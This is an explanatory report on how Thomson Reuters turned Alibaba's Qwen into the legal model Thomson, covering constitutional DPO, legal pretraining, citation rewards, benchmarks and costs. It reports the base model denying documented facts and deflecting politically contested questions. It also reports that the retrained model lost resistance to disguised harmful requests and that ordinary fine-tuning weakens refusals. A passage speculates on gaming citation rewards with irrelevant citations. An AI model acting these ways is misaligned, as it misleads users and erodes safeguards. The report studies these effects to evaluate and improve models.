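Thomson began as Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight, instruction-tuned model from Alibaba with 397 billion weights. Before adding any legal training, Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London changed how the model handles politically contested questions and named the result Snowdon. An organisation could use Snowdon as it is, but Thomson Reuters used it as the starting model for everything that followed. The developers also made a smaller Snowdon from Qwen3.6-35B, which has 35 billion weights.

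*Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's launch announcement mentioned only an open-source foundation. The chief technology officer named Qwen in an interview.

### Why a publisher wanted different answers

Thomson Reuters owns the Reuters news agency and sells products for law, tax and accounting. A journalist might ask one of its tools about the arrest of protesters in two countries and get a full account of one but only a polite deflection on the other. The second answer would be useless, and the contrast would make the publisher look biased.

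The developers call this behaviour topic-conditioned misalignment. According to their model card for the small Snowdon, which FriendliAI reproduces, it includes refusing outright to answer, denying documented facts and avoiding the question with stock phrases. It affects both factual questions and requests for opinions. To target it, subject experts listed 866 topics in Chinese politics, society and international relations.

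An external filter would be little help here, because it can block a bad answer but can't supply the missing facts. The developers had to weaken a limit already in the model's weights and train in their own.

### The Public AI Constitution

They used the Public AI Constitution for the new values. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* page lists it as a technical report from August 2026 with 14 authors. The constitution builds on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and requires a model to be broadly safe, broadly ethical, impartial, compliant with relevant guidelines and genuinely helpful. Safety and ethics take precedence over the rest.

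Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters wanted principles that outsiders could read and dispute, so they avoided the constitutions of commercial AI companies, which those companies can change when they like. The Public AI Constitution also permits free use and modification, so another organisation could edit the text and repeat the training. A public text is also useful to a publisher, because a customer who complains about an answer can check it against the published rule.

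Chen and colleagues don't claim that the model always follows the constitution. They describe alignment to it as an aspiration.

### Turning the constitution into preference pairs

The developers first made a small edit to the model's weights that weakened the unwanted behaviour, then used DPO to train in the behaviour they wanted. They call this second step constitutional DPO. Its data came from people and other models.

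For the human part, experts asked an early experimental model about ordinary subjects such as coding, medicine and mathematics, and about political, historical and social topics on which credible accounts differ or governments hold official positions. They then corrected its answers using the constitution as a guide. They made small edits where these were enough and rewrote answers whose conclusion or framing was wrong. After a check against the constitution, the corrected answer became the preferred one and the model's original became the rejected one.

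Suppose a user asks the model who started a border clash, and it repeats one government's account as fact. An expert might keep most of the wording but attribute the account to that government and add the other side's version and the independent evidence. The two answers differ mainly where the constitution matters, so the model has little else to learn from the contrast during DPO. A preferred answer written from scratch would also differ in tone and layout, and the model might learn those differences instead.

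Expert time is expensive, so the developers also produced pairs automatically. Three open models, given the constitution, rewrote answers from the starting model. Another model then judged the rewrites and discarded any that were out of date, vague or evasive, or that refused to answer. A rewriting model may have the same faults as the model it is correcting, so without this filter the training could have replaced evasive answers with better-worded evasive answers.

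The method resembles the critique and revision that Bai and colleagues used in Constitutional AI, but they trained only on the revised answers. Snowdon's developers also kept each original answer as the rejected half of a pair.

### Settings that protected other abilities

Standard DPO adds up the change in log-probability over every token of an answer, so long answers can count for more than short ones. That would be a problem here, because an answer that sets out several positions is usually longer than a deflection. The developers therefore used a version that takes the average per token:

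$$\bar{h}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If training makes every token 1 per cent more likely, the sum is about 1 for a 100-token answer and 5 for a 500-token one, but the average is 0.01 for both. The loss compares $\bar{h}$ for the preferred and rejected answers, multiplied by $\beta$ as before. Averages are small, which helps to explain why the developers tried values of 5 and 10 for $\beta$. For a 500-token answer, multiplying the average by a $\beta$ of 5 has the same effect as multiplying the sum by 0.01.

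They also tried two learning rates, two weights for the extra SFT term, two mixtures of expert and synthetic data, and DPO with and without the averaging. This gave 32 possible combinations for each version of the edited model. The learning rates were very small, at one or two ten-millionths, and the model went through the data only once. The developers chose the combination with the highest realignment score among those that kept general ability at its starting level.

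This rule makes ability a requirement for every candidate. A weighted total of the two scores would have let a large gain in neutrality offset a loss in, say, reading comprehension.

### The reported gain

The realignment score comes from Perspective Bench, a set of 80 prompts on geopolitically contested topics that the joint laboratory made for this purpose. Five language models grade each answer on six dimensions, including how many perspectives it covers and how critically it examines them. A majority vote decides which way the answer leans. The developers turn the spread of leanings across all prompts into one score from 0 to 100.

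They measured ability with CapTrack, also from the joint laboratory, which organises existing benchmarks into three groups: what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and whether it keeps to required formats and procedures. CapTrack uses only 10 to 15 per cent of the examples in each benchmark, which makes it practical to run after every stage of training. Snowdon's ability score is the average accuracy on 18 benchmarks from the first group. A separate CapTrack score measures how often the model refuses unsafe requests.

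Both sizes of Snowdon gained about 75 points on Perspective Bench. Average ability stayed within one point of its starting value. Refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 98.5 to 97.8 per cent in the small model (figures are rounded). The original Qwen models scored near the bottom for covering several perspectives, and the training corrected this without making the answers vague.

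The developers chose the final models by their scores on these same benchmarks, although they report results on test prompts that the earlier search had not used. Choosing the best of many candidates favours those that scored well by luck. Luck can't account for 75 points, but the true loss could be somewhat larger than 0.8.

### The same models on wider tests

The Thomson report also contains a broader comparison, in which the models could reason before answering. Chen and colleagues give these percentages for safety and values:

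| Test | Model size | Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | Large | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | Large | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | Large | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Political neutrality | Small | 78.5 | 91.5 | 98.5 |
| Robustness | Small | 48.7 | 47.3 | 56.3 |
| Adversarial testing | Small | 89.2 | 87.7 | 89.1 |

The large Snowdon became more neutral but did much worse on the other two tests. Its average over the three was 68.7, below Qwen's 71.4. The neutrality gain is smaller than the one on Perspective Bench. The two figures can't come from the same measurement, because a model that starts at 51.5 can't gain 75 points on a scale that ends at 100. The earlier test ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain some of the difference.

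General ability looks less stable here as well. Snowdon's overall average was again within a point of Qwen's, at 73.6 compared with 73.0. But its score on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, which consists of long legal assignments, fell from 70.6 to 56.3. Its score on legal research reports fell from 87.3 to 78.4, partly because the cited sources supported fewer of the claims. A rise from 53.0 to 74.6 on long documents helped offset these losses. CapTrack's 18 benchmarks measure what a model can do under good conditions, and they did not show the decline on work that takes many steps and several tools.

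Robustness in this comparison covers only two abilities. The first is noticing that a legal question lacks a necessary fact, such as the jurisdiction. Snowdon scored 51.1 per cent on this and Qwen scored 52.7, so nearly all of the 24.5-point fall must come from the second, which is resisting a user who encourages the model to rely on a precedent that a court has overruled. Some of these prompts ask for advice and others tell the model to draft the bad argument. Relying on overruled precedent would be among the most worrying failures for a legal publisher, and it is not an obvious one to check for after a political realignment.

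### Where the adversarial failures came from

The adversarial test has 11,167 cases. These are the pass rates for the large models with reasoning on:

| Risk category | Cases | Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of information | 2,700 | 94.7 | 65.2 | 89.8 |
| Professional boundaries | 1,200 | 99.8 | 93.2 | 98.9 |
| Resistance to manipulated instructions | 1,077 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
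| Privacy and confidentiality | 1,100 | 99.0 | 92.4 | 99.0 |
| Politics | 450 | 97.8 | 72.4 | 93.8 |
| Harmful content | 4,190 | 93.4 | 74.8 | 91.2 |
| Judging when to refuse | 450 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

Qwen failed about 450 cases and Snowdon about 2,360. More than four-fifths of the additional failures involved harmful content or unreliable information, including invented facts and claims nobody can verify.

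This is hard to reconcile with a drop of only 0.8 points in refusals. The reasoning setting doesn't explain the difference, because the pass rate for harmful content still fell from 90.6 to 76.2 with reasoning off. The prompts may be a better explanation. About 70 per cent of the harmful-content cases are altered versions of a simpler request, with the purpose disguised or the instruction embedded in something else. Snowdon may still refuse the plain requests that CapTrack tests but have become less resistant to disguised ones. This is a guess, because the published scores don't separate the two kinds of case.

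Another possible explanation is the training data. The filter removed every synthetic rewrite that refused or avoided the question, so the preferred answer in those pairs always engaged with it. That is right for a question about a protest, but a model that learns to engage more generally will also draft an argument based on an overruled case, or answer confidently without any basis for an answer. However, the small Snowdon had much the same kind of training and lost less than two points on either test. It came from a different Qwen model and is a later version of Snowdon, so the comparison can't show why it lost so little.

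The grading is also a weakness. One model, GLM-5.2, wrote most of the original prompts and graded all the answers, and nobody checked its grades against human judgement, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the same grader scored every model, so grading alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between Snowdon and Qwen.

Later training recovered most of the loss, though Thomson still failed about 740 adversarial cases, more than Qwen did. Its later DPO data included safety examples, and Thomson Reuters' *Thomson-1.0-Small* model card describes using the constitution again as a reward during RL. No published experiment separates the effects of the two. Chen and colleagues present the value stage as a possible end point. These figures suggest that an organisation with a small budget should repeat its safety tests before stopping there, and expect to add some refusal training.

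### What a model judge counts as neutral

Snowdon's neutrality score on Perspective Bench rose by 34 points, while its pass rate in the politics category of the adversarial test fell by 25. Both results could be accurate if the tests reward different answers. A model that declines to discuss a disputed territory takes no side, so the adversarial test's grader may pass it, while Perspective Bench would mark it down for leaving out the competing positions.

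The developers' second test for the small Snowdon turns the constitution into 1,219 policies on particular issues and checks each with 100 adversarial prompts. An answer that a Perspective Bench judge would accept as balanced can fail this test if it omits a required qualification about jurisdiction.

Model judges also disagree about the same answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compares three candidate judges on 2,419 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair arguing for a position and the other against it. Judges from Google and OpenAI largely agreed on whether a model had refused, with a correlation of 0.73. The judge from Cohere correlated negatively with both. It also rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two did.

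Taking a majority vote from a panel of judges, as in Perspective Bench, partly addresses this problem. If five judges each misread one answer in five, the majority is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 20 per cent of the time when they all misread the same answers.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) gives a reason to worry that judges may make the same errors. The researchers chose three judges with different political leanings and had them score three control answers, with positive numbers for the left and negative ones for the right. The left-wing answer averaged 50.1, the right-wing answer −62.3 and the balanced answer 15.5. The judges agreed closely with one another, and all three placed the balanced answer left of centre. A model trained until these judges gave it zero would be to the right of what the researchers considered balanced.

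Perspective Bench concerns disputes between countries, so its judges may not share that bias. A gain of 75 points is also too large to be explained mostly by where the judges place the centre. Qwen had been deflecting questions and denying documented facts, and most readers would notice the change. The judges' idea of the centre matters more for small differences near the top, such as Thomson's 97.3 against 93.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

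### Who should write the constitution

A working group on AI constitutionalism observes in Lawfare that a few people control the models that billions use, partly by choosing the models' values. The Public AI Constitution is an attempt to improve on this. Silverman, in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, says that experts from several countries developed it to reflect universal values.

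The group that wrote the text is still small. At least six of the 14 authors also worked on Thomson, and the two technical reports came out in the same month. Outsiders can now read the text, dispute it and change their own copies, but they may have had little chance to influence the version that shaped the model.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, argue that a constitution should state who wrote it and for whom, because hiding this makes its partiality harder to find. They want the people it affects to help write it, and they ask designers to say whether participants can decide anything or only comment. In their computer simulation, the text stayed stable even when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as good-faith members held three-quarters of the committee seats.

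Their most useful proposal for a publisher is to mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision counts as contested only if informed people still disagree about values and they divide by social group. The constitution then records the minority wording beside the main one. The question of a region's independence could qualify, and a model might then set out the main positions. Evidence can answer whether police arrested protesters on a certain day, so that question could not qualify, and a model that denies arrests that took place is wrong. "Underdetermined" suits conflicts between legal systems, where the right answer depends on the country where someone uses the model.

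People with backgrounds in politics, international relations, history and law wrote the contentious issues for Snowdon by hand. Chen and colleagues hope to automate this, since few organisations can afford such a team, but choosing the issues is itself a political judgement. The experts listed 866 topics about China, and a model could improve on all of them and still deflect questions about a country not on the list.

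## Thomson: adding legal knowledge and training the model to cite it

Snowdon had new values but no new legal training. To turn it into Thomson, the developers continued its pretraining on legal documents and news, then used DPO and RL to teach it to find, choose and cite the right sources. They did this with both sizes of Snowdon, producing a large and a small Thomson.

### Choosing 200 billion tokens

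Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters began with over 19 trillion tokens of text, some public and some owned by the company. The text included decades of news, contracts, regulatory filings, court judgments, statutes and guides for practising lawyers. DatologyAI, a firm that prepares training data, helped them produce a training set of 200 billion tokens. Roughly a third is original company documents, a third rewritten versions of such documents, and a third general text for replay.

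The work went in this order:

1. Software converts every source to one text format and removes exact duplicates where a source has many.
2. It filters documents by length and caps them at 256,000 tokens.
3. It removes text that shares a run of 13 words with any test the developers plan to use.
4. Filters discard very short, repetitive or badly formatted documents and pick out fluent, informative ones.
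5. The developers sample more heavily from documents that resemble the work the model will do.
6. Language models rewrite some of the selected documents.
7. The software mixes the three kinds of text in fixed proportions.

The third step has to come before the fifth because a search for text that resembles legal tasks would otherwise tend to select the test questions. But matching exact words doesn't catch paraphrased test questions.

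The team developed this recipe on two 8-billion-weight models, using public text in place of the company's. To find useful tests, they scored twelve versions of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, saved at different points in its pretraining, and looked for tasks on which scores reliably rose with training. Fewer than a third of the tasks had a rank correlation above 0.7 between score and amount of training. A developer who compares two datasets on a noisier test could easily pick the worse one.

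The choice of replay data also affected performance. In trials, training with DatologyAI's general mixture led to scores 5.4 points higher on coding and 7.2 points higher on questions about medical abstracts than training with a public alternative.

According to FutureCIO (2026), Thomson Reuters used less than 10 per cent of its content to train the model and plans to specialise it further rather than add more data. But Chen and colleagues see a larger training set as one of the most direct ways to improve the model.

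### Rewriting a document for training

As the EntiGraph experiment showed, a model learns facts better from varied texts than from repeated copies of one. Thomson's rewritten documents also add variety, and the developers designed them to exercise six abilities, including reading comprehension, handling long documents and applying formal rules to numbers.

Suppose a tax guide states, in the middle of a dense paragraph, that a relief of 20 per cent applies to the first £10,000 of a payment. A rewritten version might contain a question about how much relief a payment of £14,000 attracts, and the answer that the relief is £2,000, because only £10,000 of the payment counts. The training text now includes an example of how to apply the rule. It also looks more like the exchanges an instruction-tuned model already handles, so training on it should disturb the model less.

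The developers tested the rewriting models with automatic checks and extensive human review before the final run. They did not have people check every rewritten document, and they expect some to contain invented facts. They aim to reduce these errors in the next version.

### Strong training and a cautious merge

Continued pretraining is riskier for an instruction-tuned model than for a base model, because it can damage skills that the next-token loss doesn't measure, such as following a request, keeping to a format or calling a tool correctly.

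Chen and colleagues tried to preserve more of the model's general ability by using LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs, all on the same documents. Each method did so, but weakened the legal gains to a similar extent. After the later training stages, none of these models did better on either legal or general tests than one that had skipped continued pretraining.

The developers got better results by training the model aggressively during continued pretraining, then merging the new weights with the weights from before that training. If the merge keeps a fifth of the change, a weight that training moved from 0.50 to 0.90 ends up at 0.58.

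The team tried four learning rates, from 2 to 20 millionths, and four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 billion tokens. They multiplied the two to measure training strength, which varied a hundredfold. They then merged the resulting models in different ratios and gave each the same amount of later training. The best models came from strong training followed by a merge that kept only a small share of it. They beat the gentler alternatives on both legal and general tests, and also beat the model without continued pretraining.

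This is surprising, because a gentle run could also have moved the weight from 0.50 to 0.58, so the advantage can't come simply from smaller changes. A long run on a lot of text may find a better pattern of changes across all the weights, and the merge may shrink those changes without altering the pattern. The experiments don't test this explanation.

Merging and the later stages also largely removed the need for extra training on long documents, which the team had tried to restore an ability that continued pretraining had damaged.

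### Questions that the documents already answer

A model that has learned a statute may still fail to use it when a client asks a question. The next stage, DPO, needed pairs of good and bad answers, and lawyers could not write enough of them. The developers therefore built the pairs by working backwards from documents that lawyers had already written.

A language model first checks whether a passage contains enough substance for a worthwhile question. A step-by-step explanation of why a claim is out of time may pass, but a string of citations fails. Another prompt is then used to generate a question that the passage answers. Thirty per cent of these prompts call for general reasoning about the document. Others cover what would change if the facts were different, whether a stated claim holds, or how a judge, a lawyer or a layperson would approach the matter. Each question must include all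 the facts and authorities needed to answer it, because the model that answers it is not given the document.

Several models then answer the question, including the one in training. In one method, a second model reads the document and acts as a critic, while the model in training reasons from the question alone. After each step, the critic gives one hint, such as a missing important point or a flaw to correct. The model in training continues with that hint until it writes its own answer. This answer stays close to how the model already writes, which should limit forgetting, as the comparison of RL and SFT suggested.

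Finally, a judge with access to the document picks the better and worse answers for each pair. The judge can therefore prefer a plainer answer that agrees with the document to a confident one that contradicts it.

Some of the data are meant to teach the subtler skill of choosing the rules that matter for a particular issue. One example comes from a court opinion about prosecutors who allegedly directed a police investigation before any indictment and told officers not to test DNA. The question is whether qualified immunity, a limited protection for officials, covers what they did.

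| Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| Qualified immunity covers officials who did not violate clearly established law or who acted reasonably | A municipality may be liable when its own policy causes the injury |
| A complaint must state enough facts to make the claim plausible | District attorneys who represent the state have immunity in their official capacity |
| Prosecutors have absolute immunity only for acts closely tied to court proceedings | |

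All five rules come from the same opinion and cover related subjects. The two on the right concern who else might be liable, so they don't help with this question. To build such pairs automatically, a language model turns the opinion into a graph that links facts, issues and rules. Software collects the rules linked to the issue and the rules the court applied to the same facts, and uses other rules from the opinion as the rejected answer.

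### A DPO loss that also rewards imitation

The loss for each pair has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar{h}(y_w) - \bar{h}(y_l)]\big) + \alpha_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w)$$

The first part is the DPO loss with the per-token average $\bar{h}$ that Snowdon's developers used. The second is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, also averaged per token. Thomson's developers set the weight $\alpha_c$ separately for each dataset $c$, making it large where the answer must contain exact facts or follow a strict format, and small or zero where many different answers are acceptable, as with style or refusals.

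Suppose the preferred answer starts with an average token probability of about 0.60, $\beta$ is 5, and $\alpha_c$ is 1. The table compares two possible results of training.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability per token, preferred answer | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Change in log-probability per token, rejected answer | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| DPO part of the loss | 0.513 | 0.513 |
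| SFT part of the loss | 0.471 | 0.531 |
| Total | 0.984 | 1.044 |

The DPO part has the same value for both results, even though the preferred answer has become less likely in B. The SFT part makes A the better result.

Chen and colleagues used this term instead of a separate SFT stage, which they had found could cause rapid forgetting even with broad data.

They also had to decide how much of each dataset to include. They trained small models on different mixtures and used a statistical model to predict which mixture to try next, then refined the choice on the large model. They judged each mixture by the geometric mean of the model's scores on several tasks, which falls sharply if any one score is poor. This mean rose from 0.20 with the hand-picked mixture to 0.70 with the final one. The best mixture for the small models would have done worse on the large model than the hand-picked one,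 so an organisation can't assume that the best mixture from a small trial will suit a large model.

### Training the model to look things up

*RAFT*, a 2024 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, had already described a way to train a model to use the right document. Each training question comes with several documents, most of them irrelevant, and the model learns to answer by quoting the relevant one and reasoning from the quotations. In some examples, the relevant document is missing.

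Thomson also has to find the documents, whereas RAFT supplies them. In Thomson's research system, a planner splits the question into topics, researchers search for evidence on each, a summariser condenses long documents, and a reporter writes the final text with citations. The same model can fill all four roles.

To train the large Thomson for this work, the developers recorded complete research runs and cut them off at important decisions. Different models then continued each run from the same point, producing pairs of answers that differed only in that decision.

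In one example, the model had to find what Nordic leaders had said about the future of the Arctic Council. The rejected answer was a report with quotations and links to Reuters articles, even though the model had not searched for anything. The preferred answer began with three searches of the Reuters archive. A program can check whether the model called a search tool, so no lawyer or judge model had to compare the two answers.

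Another pair concerned McKenzie friends, people who help a litigant without being their lawyer. The question was about Scottish courts, but the document described English practice. Both summaries noted this mismatch. The rejected one also included a case citation and a claim that courts let McKenzie friends speak only "in exceptional circumstances", neither of which was in the document. A judge model scored the rejected summary 0.71 for factual support, compared with 0.94 for the preferred one.

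### Rewards for accurate citation

DPO taught the model these decisions from recorded examples. In RL, the model did the research itself, and the developers scored the results. One reward measures factuality, which is how well the cited sources support the report's claims. A judge model splits the report into separate claims and checks each against the sources cited in the same paragraph.

| Result of the check | Score |
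|---|---|
| The source supports the claim | 1 |
| The source partly supports it | 0.5 |
| The claim has no citation | 0.1 |
| The source is irrelevant | 0.05 |
| The source contradicts the claim | 0 |

The reward is the average score over all claims. A report with ten claims, six fully supported and one in each of the four remaining rows, earns 6.65 / 10 = 0.665. An irrelevant citation scores slightly less than no citation, so the model gains nothing by attaching sources at random. A claim without its own citation can still get full marks if it follows from claims that the judge has already verified.

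Programs check other properties. One looks up each citation in a database to make sure that the source exists. Another confirms that a case name and the link beside it lead to the same document. A third discourages the model from citing one safe source over and over:

$$D = \frac{\text{number of different sources}}{\sum_i \sqrt{n_i}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times the report cites source $i$. A report that cites two sources once each and a third four times scores 3 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.75. The square root allows for some repetition, since lawyers often have good reason to cite the leading case more than once in a memo.

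In the first RL stage of the small Thomson, the share of claims fully supported by their citations rose from about 47 to 65 per cent, and the share without a citation fell from 13 to about 1 per cent. Teaching the model to choose relevant sources was harder. The share of claims with irrelevant citations fell only from 19 to 14 per cent.

For drafting and general legal reasoning, a judge model gives each answer four to six scores from 1 to 7. The developers combine them with a geometric mean, so an answer with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 gets 4.3 instead of the ordinary average of 5.5. A fluent draft with one serious weakness therefore can't get a high reward.

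Judge models don't always give the same answer the same score, and this noise can drown out real differences in quality. Chen and colleagues estimated it by scoring each answer several times and calculating

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{judge}}} - 1$$

The numerator is the variance of single scores among different answers to one prompt, and the denominator is the variance when the judge scores one answer repeatedly. If these are 0.05 and 0.04, the SNR is 0.5, so the noise is twice as large as the real differences. The team rejected judge settings in which noise dominated. They also compared the judge's scores with expert ratings, because a consistent judge can still disagree with lawyers.

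### What improved and what got worse

These are percentages for the large models:

| Test | Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| US bar exam questions | 86.8 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| Law school exam questions | 83.5 | 79.8 | 82.9 |
| Final review of contracts | 40.9 | 55.4 | 56.3 |
| Legal summaries | 82.5 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
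| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |

Thomson's most impressive legal result is its 15.1-point gain on the Harvey benchmark, which puts it within 1.2 points of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. Its RL training included similar work, in which the model reads supplied files and produces a finished document. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, say it performs well because "it knows the work". The table suggests it learned how to do the work more than it learned new law, since its bar exam score rose by only 4 points and its law school score fell slightly.

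Some of the gains did not come from legal training, since Snowdon already had nearly all the improvement in contract review and long documents. Qwen's score of 53.0 on long documents is suspiciously low, since the much smaller Qwen model scored 73.8. Long documents and political neutrality together account for just over half of the rise in the overall average from Qwen to Thomson.

Most of the loss in coding also predates the legal training, because Snowdon had already lost three of the four points. Of the two tests in the coding average, Thomson scored 33.2 on repairing real software, almost the same as Qwen's 33.8, but fell from 54.0 to 48.3 on command-line tasks. Thomson's two scores average 40.8 rather than the published 39.9, so the true loss may be nearer three points. Chen and colleagues weren't trying to improve coding, but they point out that it matters more and more for models that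 work with files and tools.

The two sizes of Thomson differ on research reports in a way that the total score does not show. The table gives factuality and completeness (how much of the necessary content a report covers), both from 0 to 1.

| Research reports | Large Qwen | Large Thomson | Small Qwen | Small Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, factuality | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Legal, completeness | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
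| Tax, factuality | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Tax, completeness | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Journalism, factuality | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Journalism, completeness | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The large Thomson's answers cover more than Qwen's, but its citations support its claims slightly less often. The small Thomson improved on factuality in all three fields. A note in the developers' list of rewards limits at least some use of the factuality and citation rewards to the small model, which may explain the difference. The large model also had more legal factuality to regain, because Snowdon's had fallen to 0.71.

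The legal and tax tests contain only 53 and 48 questions, so differences of two or three hundredths could easily be chance. The small model's gain in tax, from 0.68 to 0.89, is much less likely to be chance. But the relevance of its legal reports fell from 0.99 to 0.86. This may be a side effect of better citations, since a model can raise its share of supported claims by adding irrelevant ones that are easy to support.

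Training also raised scores slightly more than extra computation when answering did. The developers had Qwen write three answers to each question and then combine them into a fourth, which raised its average on four groups of tests by 6.1 points, to 71.2. Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer, at roughly a quarter of the running cost.

### The blind study and the databases

In a separate study, 35 attorney editors compared Thomson with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote 3,035 tasks of the kind they would give an AI model in their daily work, about two-thirds of them legal. For each task, they saw Thomson's answer beside one from a randomly chosen system among the other five, without knowing which was which.

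On legal tasks, the editors preferred Thomson in 54 to 64 per cent of comparisons, depending on the rival, and preferred the rival in 26 to 33 per cent. The results on general tasks were closer. Thomson won 59 per cent of comparisons against GPT-5.5 and lost 27 per cent, but against GPT-5.6 Terra it won 43 per cent and lost 40 per cent. The editors rated Thomson's answers about the same as its rivals' for legal soundness. They rated its legal answers 5 to 10 points higher out of 100 for completeness, and higher by a similar margin for usefulness.

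Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals had the open web. A lawyer with a subscription to a legal database would also tend to give more complete answers than an equally good lawyer without one.

The developers compared the full Thomson system with a version that had only the news search. On legal tasks, editors preferred the full system 57 per cent of the time and the reduced one 24 per cent. That margin is about the same as Thomson's advantage over its rivals, so access to the databases could account for most of the legal result. The full system also had more detailed instructions, which may have contributed. On general tasks, the reduced version did slightly better, winning 39 per cent of comparisons and losing 32 per cent.

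The published comparison does not test the reduced version against the rivals. Such a test would instead disadvantage Thomson, which would have less access to information than the rivals had.

The research reports are a fairer comparison, because every model used the same tools and databases. On these, the large Thomson scored 88.9, Qwen 87.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 90.8. A publisher that connected an unmodified Qwen to its databases would therefore get legal research almost as good as Thomson's. The stronger reasons for fine-tuning are Thomson's large lead over Qwen on the long assignments in the Harvey benchmark and the change in values.

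### What it cost

The final training run for the large Thomson took three weeks and, by the developers' estimate, less than 450,000 US dollars in processor time. It used Nvidia's B200 processors:

| Stage | Days | Processor-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 11.8 | 36,337 | 41% |
| DPO, both stages | 0.7 | 1,002 | 1% |
| RL, first stage | 2.7 | 15,360 | 17% |
| RL, second stage | 5.7 | 35,144 | 40% |

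DPO took very little compute, and Snowdon's value training took only another 210 processor-hours. RL took a lot of compute because the model had to carry out long research tasks, and 32 extra processors ran the judge models that scored them.

The whole programme, including staff, experts, outside suppliers and the experiments needed to find the recipe, cost about 40 million dollars, nearly ninety times as much as the final run. Nordqvist (2026), in *Thomson Reuters spends $40 million to build proprietary AI model*, reports that the money was spent over two years. The three months given in *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* cover only the time from the first experiments with the large Qwen model to the finished Thomson.

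Another organisation could avoid some of this expense by reusing the published methods, but it would still need its own documents, experts and tests. Thomson's developers had a technical team of up to three dozen people, and experts who wrote more than 11,000 test items.

### Where the product uses Thomson

Thomson Reuters (2026) says it fully owns and controls the model, but CoCounsel, the legal assistant that uses it, still depends partly on other companies. SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) reports that CoCounsel first used Thomson in Tabular Analysis, a feature for reviewing large numbers of documents. Thomson is the default model there, but administrators can choose another, and CoCounsel uses outside models for other work. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal* (2026) also announces connections to third-party tools such as Anthropic's Claude.

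Document review is a sensible place to start. The user supplies the documents, so the model relies less on its memory, and a cheaper model saves more money when the volume is high. Thomson scored 79.7 on the developers' document review tests, compared with 74.1 for Qwen and 78.9 for Claude Opus 4.8.

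## When ordinary domain fine-tuning weakens guardrails

Snowdon lost some of its resistance to adversarial requests when its developers tried to change its values. A model can also lose guardrails when its developer fine-tunes it on harmless data without intending to change how it handles dangerous requests.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one pass through the data, the model gave highly harmful answers to 31.8 per cent of the test requests. The original model did so for 1.8 per cent in a related test with a different system prompt. The paper also shows that people can remove guardrails on purpose, which is a separate problem.

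### Small models in health, law and finance

Alpaca is a general dataset, whereas *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three small instruction-tuned models on public data from three professional fields. The healthcare data were exam questions and yes-or-no questions about research abstracts, and the legal tasks were identifying a case's holding and finding clauses in contracts. Each model then received 200 harmful requests, and a program counted every answer without a phrase such as "I cannot" as a failure to refuse. A second test, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model chooses true statements over common misconceptions.

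| Model | Measure | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harmful requests not refused (%) | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmful requests not refused (%) | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | TruthfulQA score | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TruthfulQA score | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |

The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests before fine-tuning, so it had no guardrail to weaken. The other two refused less often after training in every field, but most of the changes were small. After legal training, Gemma refused only one or two fewer of the 200 requests. Its drop in TruthfulQA score after healthcare training is more worrying for a medical assistant, and a developer who tested only refusals would have missed it.

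### Medical models and a robot in a hospital room

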